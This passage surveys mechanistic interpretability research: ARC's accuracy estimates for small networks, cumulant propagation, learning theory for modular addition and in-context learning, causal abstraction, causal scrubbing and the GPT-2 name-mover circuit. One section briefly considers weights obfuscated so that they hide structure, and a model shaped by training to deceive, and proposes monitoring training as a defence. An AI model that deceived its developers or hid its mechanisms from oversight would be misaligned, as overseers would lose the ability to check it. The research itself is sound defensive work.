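| x₁ above rx₀ | A only | negative | first number, correct |
| x₁ below px₀ | B only | positive | second number, correct |
| x₁ between px₀ and rx₀ | both | (αp + βr)x₀ − (α + β)x₁ | depends on the weights |

The first two answers are always right, because r is at least 1 and p is at most 1. In the third case, the network changes its answer when x₁/x₀ passes (αp + βr)/(α + β). This is a weighted average of p and r, and for a perfect network it would be exactly 1. Training brought it to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048) of that value. A negative x₀ gives the same three cases with q and s in place of p and r, and training brought the corresponding average equally close to 1.

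So the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. If each pair is a point on a plane, the correct boundary is the diagonal x₁ = x₀, and the network's boundary is a line whose slope differs from the diagonal's by about 1/2,048. The two lines meet at an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, and the network errs on points between them. These points form two wedges, one for positive x₀ and one for negative x₀, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. Normally distributed pairs are equally likely to lie in every direction, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000. ARC ran the network and measured a rate very close to this.

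The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same accuracy. ARC counts its surprise as 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1, takes 14 bits. Checking which of the two numbers has the larger coefficient in Δ, in each of the four cases where only one stored value is above 0, takes 4 bits. Finding that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ takes 11 bits in each of the two remaining cases, which adds 22.

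The four comparisons follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s, so a stricter count would give 36. The difference matters little here, but it shows that the total depends on how someone writes the explanation. ARC's judgement that 40 bits amounts to full understanding is also less precise than the number suggests. ARC did not measure how much optimisation the training applied, and argues only that 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The network that ARC then built by hand is better evidence of understanding. With p, q, r and s all equal to 1 and equal output weights, Δ is always a positive multiple of x₀ − x₁, so the network is right every time.

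### From 32 parameters to 432

The ten-parameter analysis went through the cases one by one, which soon becomes impractical because the number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length. For a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. It roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and ARC believes that it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of the network. ARC used this analysis to build a network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

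The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, stores 16 values and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC could work out what five of the 16 values do. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Together they do the same arithmetic as the toy network a + ReLU(b − a). Each of the other three combines these values into another maximum and subtracts the latest number from it. One of these maxima covers all the numbers so far, and the other two each leave out one earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design a network with 22 stored values that is 99% accurate.

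Many researchers would call this a successful circuit analysis. The claims about the five values come directly from the weights, and the hand-built network shows that the algorithm can work. ARC regards the explanation as incomplete because it does not yield a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 values have dense connections that nobody has matched to parts of the hand-built design, and small approximation errors add up. Requiring such an estimate is demanding but reasonable for the claim that the trained network works *because* it computes these maxima, since the 22-value design shows only that a network could work this way.

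The Alignment Research Center (ARC) challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. To prevent lucky guesses, a method has to work on average over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. The challenge seems to have still been open in mid-2026, when ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described such estimation for trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models".

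### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had much more success with untrained networks. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues described a method for estimating a randomly weighted MLP's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

A unit's average output is easy to calculate in the first layer. Each unit there takes a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. The sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ equal to the length of the unit's weight vector. After the rectifier, the average is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. In later layers the inputs are no longer independent or exactly normal, so the algorithm carries a summary of their joint distribution from layer to layer.

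The summary consists of *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances, which describe how far values spread and how they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The algorithm, called *cumulant propagation*, combines the cumulants according to the weights at each weight matrix. At each rectifier, it replaces the function with a sum of polynomials and drops the terms that should be small. Its estimate is the set of first-order cumulants after the last layer.

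Dropping terms works because the network is wide. Each unit adds up many weakly related numbers, so its input is close to normally distributed, and the higher cumulants matter less as the width n grows. The average squared error of an algorithm that tracks cumulants up to order K shrinks roughly as 1/nᴷ. But removing two refinements that deal with cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once stopped the error from shrinking with width.

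To reach an average squared error of about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of roughly n² operations each. The best version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε² operations in total, so it is faster by a factor of n. Wu and colleagues prove this on average over the random weights, for a fixed number of layers, large enough widths and small enough ε. Their proof covers polynomial functions in place of the rectifier, though they expect it to extend further.

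They tested the rectifier by experiment, comparing their estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was typically between 10 and 100, and sometimes over 100. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

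The method also did well on rare events, which are ARC's main concern. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. That many samples would usually include no instance of the event.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops estimates that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as finding the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. None of these problems involves learned parameters either.

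### A contest that sampling did well in

ARC wanted better methods for deep networks, so in 2026 it organised a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants wrote programs that took the weights of random MLPs and estimated each final-layer unit's average output. The organisers limited the number of arithmetic operations and ranked programs mainly by squared error. They allowed any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

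In Phase 1 the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget allowed roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The theorem covers large widths at a fixed depth, so this result does not contradict it, but it shows that the advantage over sampling disappears at a depth that is modest for a language model. ARC's expectation was about the best possible algorithm, so a contest lasting a few weeks could not refute it.

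The organisers made the Phase 2 networks four times as wide and half as deep, explicitly to make cumulant propagation more competitive, so a win for propagation in that phase would be weaker evidence than a win in Phase 1 would have been. Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

### From random networks to trained ones

A method that assumes there is no structure works best on random weights, because they have hardly any. Training adds the structure that mechanistic claims are about, so success with random networks is weak evidence that ARC's approach will explain trained ones.

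The evidence from trained networks is less encouraging. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), ARC's Jacob Hilton described tests on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the model's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but more sophisticated methods that used only inputs and outputs did better still. Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate another. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because their guarantees for the method apply only to random weights.

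The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that every network starts out random. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder. One idea is to split the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part that cumulant propagation can handle. In June 2026, an ARC researcher wrote of this work in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the programme, that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully ...".

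### What counts as mechanistic

The matching sampling principle also depends on a word that ARC has not defined. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole network, a single neuron or any other object.

The rule allows researchers to run experiments but restricts what they can infer from the results. Suppose someone wants to know whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors, scoring +1 for even and −1 for odd. They check 1,000 numbers at random and find that 520 have an even count and 480 an odd count. Sampling gives an estimated average score of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other billion numbers are like these. A mechanistic estimator can start from a presumption that even and odd counts are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The 1,000 results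 then change the estimate only for the numbers checked, which gives an average of 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

Other cases are harder to classify. One contestant, in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026), trained a model on 500,000 random networks to learn the layer-by-layer update instead of deriving it. The program never samples the network it is estimating, but it generalises from the measured averages of other networks, which ARC's rule seems to forbid. Realistic inputs raise a similar problem, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC allows sampling there, on the grounds that nothing has optimised the world to look good to a model's developers, as training may have optimised the model.

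ARC tried to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal property. If you add up the squared error of sampling after one sample, two samples and so on, the total grows without limit, like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this total finite. Researchers or AI systems could then have searched for estimators with that property without judging whether they were mechanistic. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the conjecture, which they verified with the proof-checking language Lean. The property was also an imperfect substitute for "mechanistic", because methods that spread their samples more evenly than chance often have it too.

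The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues say it only slightly lowers their confidence in their deeper conjectures. But the principle is still a conjecture about an informal category, so nobody can strictly prove or refute it yet.

### Weights that hide their structure

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code except which outputs follow from which inputs. A neural network is a program, so the same could in principle be done to its weights. No efficient method of analysing the finished weights could then reveal more than the network's input-output behaviour. The argument gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such weights, but ARC takes this worst case seriously because it wants estimates that hold even for a model that training has shaped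 to deceive.

ARC proposes monitoring the network during training, because structure that is impossible to extract from the finished network might still be visible when it first appears. A monitor could record that structure and pass it to the estimator as advice. If ARC is right, the final weights are not always enough evidence for a claim about a network's mechanism, and researchers would also need a record of how the weights came about.

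ARC does not yet know what such a record should contain, but its best guess involves short programs that would generate the network. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce every weight. But running that program means repeating the whole training, so an estimator would also need longer programs that produce the same weights faster.

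## The view that a claim needs a theory of why training produces the mechanism

The training record that ARC wants would help to explain the one network it came from, while a theory of what training produces would apply to other networks too. People who want such a theory can argue that, without one, no amount of further study of a single network will show whether every similar network learns the same mechanism or whether it is an accident of one random seed. Training more networks helps, but it only adds cases where the mechanism appeared. It doesn't explain why the mechanism appeared, so nobody can tell from those cases what will happen with ten times as much data or a different nonlinear function.

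### A physics to go with the biology

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it *learning mechanics* and liken it to physics, and they liken mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory would make average-case predictions that researchers test by experiment, which puts it closer to ARC's estimates than to compact proofs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic partly because the architecture, data, objective and weight-update rule are all explicitly specified, and anyone running the training can record every weight at every step. The theory is difficult to develop because these ingredients interact in complicated ways.

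Interpretability researchers work from the assumptions that features correspond to directions in activation space, that a circuit sits in particular components, that each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A researcher who ablates five heads and calls them a circuit relies on at least the second assumption. A theory of why training produces a mechanism could give these assumptions a firmer basis by deriving, from the data and the training process, when each one holds and when it fails.

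Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics can help interpretability by explaining how mechanisms form, as evolution helped biology by explaining much of an organ's structure through its history. In return, they want interpretability researchers to supply well-described phenomena for theorists to explain, since much of the older theory assumed data far simpler than what networks process in practice.

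Simon and colleagues say that interpretability has "already borne fruit", and they do not dismiss findings that lack a theory. Some claims can be established without a theory of why training produces the mechanism. Anyone can check from its wiring that the toy network a + ReLU(b − a) starts from a and adds the amount, if any, by which b exceeds a, regardless of how it got its weights. A theory of training is needed to extend the claim to other networks. It could also help to choose between algorithms that fit the same experiments, if training is much more likely to produce one of them.

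They expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time, and hope for "local theories" of particular parts in the meantime. One local theory already connects small models to large ones. It describes how the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, should change with a network's width, so developers can tune the rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. But the proof is about the limit of very large widths, and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

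### Adding numbers with waves

Modular addition is the mechanism that theorists have studied most closely. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by p, so for p = 7 the answer to 3 + 5 is 1. Trained networks do this with waves. For inputs a and b, a wave of frequency k gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score is 1 when c is the right answer. A wrong answer can score close to 1, as c = 2 does in the first column below, but not at every frequency.

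| Candidate answer to 3 + 5 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network with one hidden layer produces such scores. Each hidden unit has one weight for every possible input number and one for every possible answer. After training, both sets of weights form waves of the same frequency. The weight for input a is proportional to cos(2πka/p + φ) and the weight for answer c to cos(2πkc/p + ψ), where the *phases* φ and ψ shift the waves sideways. In trained networks, ψ is always twice φ.

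This relationship matters when a unit adds its two input weights, squares the sum and multiplies it by an output weight. By trigonometric identities, the result contains the desired score, which does not depend on φ, and two unwanted terms, which do. If many units share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly round the circle, the unwanted terms cancel.

The cancellation leaves unwanted smaller peaks at 2a and 2b, because the strength of each unit's contribution depends on a − b. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the formula that He and colleagues prove gives the right answer a score of 2.5 in suitable units, while 6 and 3 (the remainders of 2 × 3 and 2 × 5 after division by 7) score 0.75 and the rest score −1. The network still answers correctly, but the smaller peaks reduce its margin.

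They observed these patterns in a network with p = 23 and 512 hidden units that used the rectifier instead of squaring. Every unit had converged to one frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies were present. When they replaced the rectifier in the trained network with squaring or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, roughly chance. This fits the explanation well, because the cancellation removes the part of the rectifier that reverses sign with its input and leaves the part that doesn't.

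### Why training selects the waves

A random set of weights is a mixture of all frequencies, so a theory has to explain how each unit ends up with one. He and colleagues analyse the early stage of training from very small weights. The network's outputs are then almost the same for every answer, and as a result the units hardly affect one another. Within a unit, the frequencies hardly affect one another either. Let α and β be the sizes of a frequency's input and output waves, and let D = 2φ − ψ be its misalignment. The input wave then grows at the rate

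2pαβ cos D,

while D shrinks towards zero. If two frequencies start at the same size, one with D = 0 initially grows twice as fast as one with D = 60°, and one with D above 90° shrinks at first. Since the rate also rises with α and β, an early lead widens. He and colleagues prove that when all the frequencies in a unit start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights settle the outcome.

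The theorems assume that the units square their inputs, that the training data include every possible pair of numbers, and that training changes the weights continuously instead of in steps. The weights must start very small, and the analysis applies only while they stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The result on alignment also leaves out some approximation errors.

Squaring is an awkward choice because He and colleagues found that networks using it often train badly, with a few units growing much faster than the rest. They prove much less about rectifier networks, which train well. For a rectifier unit that already has a single frequency, they bound how much one training step adds at other frequencies. At three times the unit's frequency, the step adds on the order of a ninth as much as it does at the unit's own frequency.

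They have only experimental evidence for their account of *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to get unseen examples right. They trained on 75% of the pairs and tracked the frequencies in each unit. The network first fitted the training pairs with noisy waves. *Weight decay*, a standard penalty that keeps shrinking all the weights, then removed the weaker frequencies as accuracy on unseen pairs rose.

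In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that this analysis presupposes that waves are the right thing to look for, because it breaks the weights into waves from the outset. They start from the training data instead. In every example whose first number is 2, the second number b is paired with the answer b + 2, so these examples describe a shift by 2. Each value of the first number gives its own shift. Wang and colleagues show that when the weights are small, these shifts largely determine how training changes the weights. Shifting a wave by any amount leaves its frequency unchanged, so each frequency evolves nearly independently of the others. The waves can therefore be derived from the data without first being observed in a trained network.

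This approach can also predict results on other tasks. Wang and colleagues applied it to XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and outputs a 1 wherever their digits differ. For XOR, the analysis gives patterns of +1s and −1s, called the Hadamard basis, instead of waves. In networks trained on XOR with numbers from 0 to 63, units with these patterns appeared and grew as predicted. This is better evidence for the theory than another explanation of modular addition would be, because the answer there was already known. The result supports a claim about which patterns the weights contain, but not yet a full account of how the network combines them.

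Their tests on modular addition were more detailed but smaller. With p = 7, they took 50 units and ran both a simplified model of training and real training from the same starting weights. About half the units developed a dominant frequency in real training, and the simplified model produced the same frequency for 93% of those. Guessing among the three frequencies would be right about a third of the time. They also argue that a unit must grow past a threshold set by weight decay to survive. In larger networks trained with some wrong labels, no weight decay led to pure memorisation and too much prevented learning. With an intermediate amount, the networks were right on unseen pairs and did not fit the wrong labels.

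The derivation depends on the curvature of the nonlinear function at zero. Networks that use a function with no curvature there, such as tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve), should therefore fail, and tanh networks did generalise very poorly in the experiments. The derivation does not apply to the rectifier, which has a corner at zero, yet rectifier networks also succeed. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

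Small changes to the architecture can alter what training produces. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks with one to four layers. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the input numbers use every frequency, as He and colleagues found. With another layer or learned input vectors, networks use far fewer frequencies, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p.

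McCracken and colleagues prove that a small number of frequencies is enough. By their formula, 11 random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than half of the right answer's score when p is 100, and 22 do so when p is 10,000. But the theorem assumes that the units already compute waves, so it does not explain why training stops at a small number. Researchers separately dispute whether all these networks run the same algorithm, offering rival explanations of the same weights.

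### How attention can carry out a step of learning

Researchers chose modular addition because it is easy to analyse, whereas *in-context learning* occurs in the ordinary use of language models. If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, a model can often do the next one correctly without any change to its weights. One proposal is that the model runs gradient descent inside its activations, adjusting a small inner model to fit the examples.

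von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can do this for linear regression. Their layer uses *linear attention*, which omits the step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1.

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and then asks for y when x = 3. The inner model is y = wx, with w starting at 0. For N examples and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error changes w to

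(η/N)(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂).

With η = 0.2 this is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so after one step the prediction for x = 3 is 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

An attention head can compute the same number without storing w. It scores each example by multiplying that example's x by the new x, which gives 3 and 6. It then copies each example's y, multiplies each copy by its score and adds the results to get 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by η/N, a constant that the head's weights can contain, gives 3. The two calculations agree for any examples because they add the same products in a different order.

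Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such layers on random regression problems, with ten examples per prompt. The trained layers' errors closely matched those of one step of gradient descent, and weights partway between the trained and the constructed ones worked equally well. The researchers hypothesised that language models learn in context in a similar way, but expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

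### From could to will

The construction establishes that some weights carry out gradient descent but leaves open whether training finds them. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took up this question in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. They prove that, for one layer of linear attention and random regression problems with normally distributed inputs, weights that carry out one step of gradient descent achieve the lowest possible average error. In general the step is *preconditioned*, meaning it is longer in some directions than in others to suit the spread of the inputs.

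The theorem also gives the best step size, which is n/(n + d + 1) when the inputs have d independent components of equal spread and the prompt contains n examples. With ten components, that is about 0.48 for 10 examples and 0.99 for 1,000, so the best layer takes a smaller step when the prompt has fewer examples.

Training does not necessarily reach a solution with the lowest error. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that, for one layer, continuous gradient descent on the weights does reach such a solution from suitable starting values. Together, the two results come close to meeting the demand for a theory of training, since they identify the mechanism and show that training leads to it.

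The guarantees weaken quickly with depth. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues identify the best weights only among those with a particular pattern of zeros and symmetries. For more layers, they prove only that certain weights that carry out several steps of gradient descent are *critical points*, where the slope of the error is zero. Training might miss these points or find better weights. In their experiments with three layers, training did reach weights of the predicted form, with errors close to zero.

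### A test in LLaMA

None of these theorems covers language models, which are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text rather than to solve regression problems laid out as pairs, and whose attention layers are not linear. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that suitable weights exist from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces them, and argue that evidence for the first had been treated as evidence for the second.

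They tested the second claim in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on four text-classification datasets. They gave the model up to eight examples in its prompt and recorded its predictions. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples with gradient descent and recorded its predictions without the examples in the prompt. If in-context learning were equivalent to this fine-tuning, the two sets of predictions would match.

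The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The prompted model was also more accurate in most settings. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, and fine-tuning needed hundreds of examples to reach an accuracy comparable to prompting with a few.

A cleaner argument is that LLaMA's predictions change with the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. LLaMA therefore cannot be doing exactly what ordinary gradient descent does. Variants of gradient descent that take a few examples at a time are also sensitive to order, but Shen and colleagues found them much less sensitive than LLaMA.

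Their objection based on the weights is less convincing. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the weight matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream, and the weight matrices with it, would replace the zeros with nonzero values without changing the computation.

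The fine-tuning comparison is also an imperfect test of the proposal that attention trains a small inner model, because fine-tuning changes LLaMA itself. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only one matrix in a single layer, and again found a mismatch. But they could not search all the places where an inner model might be. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, though their results rule out the claim that prompting LLaMA amounts to fine-tuning it on the same examples.

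### Exact theorems that explain little

A theorem can also apply to every transformer and still reveal little about how any of them learns. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a small change to the weights of the block's MLP. Suppose the MLP's first step multiplies its input by 2. Without the examples in the prompt, the attention layer passes it a 3, and with them a 4, so the result rises from 6 to 8. Changing the weight from 2 to 8/3 gives the same 8 without the examples. In real layers, the inputs are vectors, the weights are matrices, and the change to the weights has rank one.

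Adding the examples one at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra, because any sequence of changes can be written as gradient descent on some objective. The equivalence also holds for untrained networks with random weights, so it can't by itself explain why trained ones learn from examples. The weight change depends on the question that follows the examples, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all questions. To recover gradient descent on an ordinary regression error, Dherin and colleagues have to return to linear attention with specially chosen weights.

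Work on full-size models since then has mostly compared behaviour. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain earlier answers and scores for their quality. They construct attention weights that imitate a standard reinforcement-learning update, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, they found that attention to an example rises with its score and that outputs shift towards the high-scoring examples. These results fit their construction, but would also fit almost any other method of favouring good examples.

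*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) illustrates the same problem. It reports that in-context learning behaves like classifiers trained by gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and also like nearest-neighbour classifiers, which fit no inner model and copy the labels of the most similar examples. If both comparisons succeed, neither can show which method the model uses. Gradient descent on an inner model would involve intermediate quantities that copying labels does not, such as the inner model's current estimate of the rule. If researchers could locate that estimate in a language model's activations, change it, and see the answers change to match, they would have much more direct evidence.

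## The view that intervention experiments are enough

Researchers usually support a mechanistic claim by changing something inside a network and checking whether the output changes as predicted, and many see no need for a proof as well. Biologists learned much of what they know about mechanisms through similar experiments. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA can carry a trait from one strain of bacteria to another. An enzyme that destroyed the DNA in their extract stopped the transfer, while enzymes that break down protein did not. They did not deduce this from the laws of chemistry, but biologists don't consider it less secure for that reason.

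Networks are easier to experiment on than bacteria because a network can serve as its own control, while a biologist has to compare treated cells with untreated ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can hold claims about a network's structure to "the highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation" because they can measure and change every part of it exactly. Interventions also test a claim more directly than accuracy bounds do, because they change the step that the claim describes.

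### Moving a value from one run to another

An ablation can show that a part of a network matters, but not what it represents. A researcher can use an *interchange intervention* to find that out, by running the network on one input (the *base*) and replacing an activation with the value it takes on another input (the *source*).

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y at some location L and then adds z. On the base input 1, 2, 3, the network returns 6. On the source input 4, 5, 6, the partial sum is 9, so copying L's activation from the source run into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. If L held only x, the result would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the sum of all three digits, the result would be 15.

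Write N(a; L ← a′) for the network's output on base a when L's activation comes from source a′, and A(a; S ← a′) for the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The hypothesis predicts that

N(a; L ← a′) = A(a; S ← a′) = x′ + y′ + z

for every base and source. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, few enough to test them all, and the complete set of results would prove the prediction. In a language model, researchers can only test a sample of pairs.

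An easier method is to train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict x + y from the activations. But a probe can succeed even if the rest of the network never uses the sum, and Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which this happens.

### When an algorithm describes a network

*Causal abstraction* extends this idea to whole algorithms. A researcher first proposes an *alignment*, which assigns a group of activations to each variable in the algorithm and gives a rule for translating the group's values into the variable's values. The alignment ignores any activations left over. Let τ translate the state of the whole network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

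τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that the alignment can translate. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the translated change in the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this accuracy is just the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree, which is purely behavioural evidence.

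The condition can rule out descriptions that fit every output. The toy network ½[a + b + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)] returns the larger of two numbers. It could be described as checking which number is larger and then returning that one, with the two units holding the result of the check. Suppose the base is a = 2, b = 5 and the source is a = 9, b = 1. After the swap, the described algorithm should return the base's a, which is 2, because a is larger in the source. The network receives the source's unit values, 8 and 0, and returns ½(2 + 5 + 8 + 0) = 7.5. The units hold the size of the gap as well as its direction. The description "add the gap to the total and halve the result" correctly predicts 7.5. Geiger and colleagues use the first description to illustrate abstraction in almost the same network, but it fails by their own definition.

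In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to take two pairs of shapes and report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. No algorithm was apparent in the weights. Researchers then searched for a rotation of the activations, in effect a new set of coordinates, and found one in which some values behaved like the variables "first pair matches" and "second pair matches". Such searches make the method usable, but they give a researcher more freedom to find an alignment that fits.

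### Making every permitted swap at once

Another method tests a hypothesis by making all the replacements inside a network that should not harm its performance if the hypothesis is true. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains the method with a network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether either test succeeded. It also says that the third number and part C are irrelevant.

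If the hypothesis is right, a researcher running the network on 5, 6, 7 can replace A's activation with the one from a run on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is above 3 in both. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's can come from any input. The algorithm applies the same reasoning to whatever feeds into each part, back to the input, and chooses at random among the permitted replacements. The network then runs on a mixture of activations from many inputs, and its performance should not change if the hypothesis is correct.

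Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On their scale, 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is its performance against randomly shuffled answers. The basic hypothesis was that three heads pass on all the important information. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when it included more detail about how the first two heads do this, 84% when it included more detail about the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. The most detailed test mixed activations from up to 51 inputs. The researchers' first account of how a two-layer language model continues repeated text recovered 35%, and they raised this to 86% by adding pathways they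 had left out.

Causal scrubbing is good at exposing what a hypothesis leaves out, but a wrong hypothesis can still pass. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If a network contains parts that hurt its performance on the chosen inputs, a hypothesis that ignores them can score too well. Redwood Research therefore treats its explanations as arguments that later arguments may overturn, as ARC does with heuristic explanations.

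Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the work's main contribution was negative results, and that these led the group to give up interpretability. Shlegeris still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. This criticizes the explanations more than the experiments. If anything, it supports the view that interventions can test explanations, since some did badly even though their authors believed them.

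### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and items, the model's logit for the right name was higher than its logit for the other name 99.3% of the time, and 3.56 higher on average.

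A simple algorithm for the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found three main groups of heads that roughly carry out these steps:

- *Duplicate token heads* work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) work at the last word. They pick up this signal and steer the next group's attention away from "John".
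- *Name mover heads* also work at the last word. They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The researchers worked backwards from the output with *path patching*. This method replaces what one head sends along chosen connections with what it would send for a sentence containing three unrelated names. This shows what the head affects directly. They first found the name movers, then the heads that direct the name movers' attention, and continued backwards in the same way.

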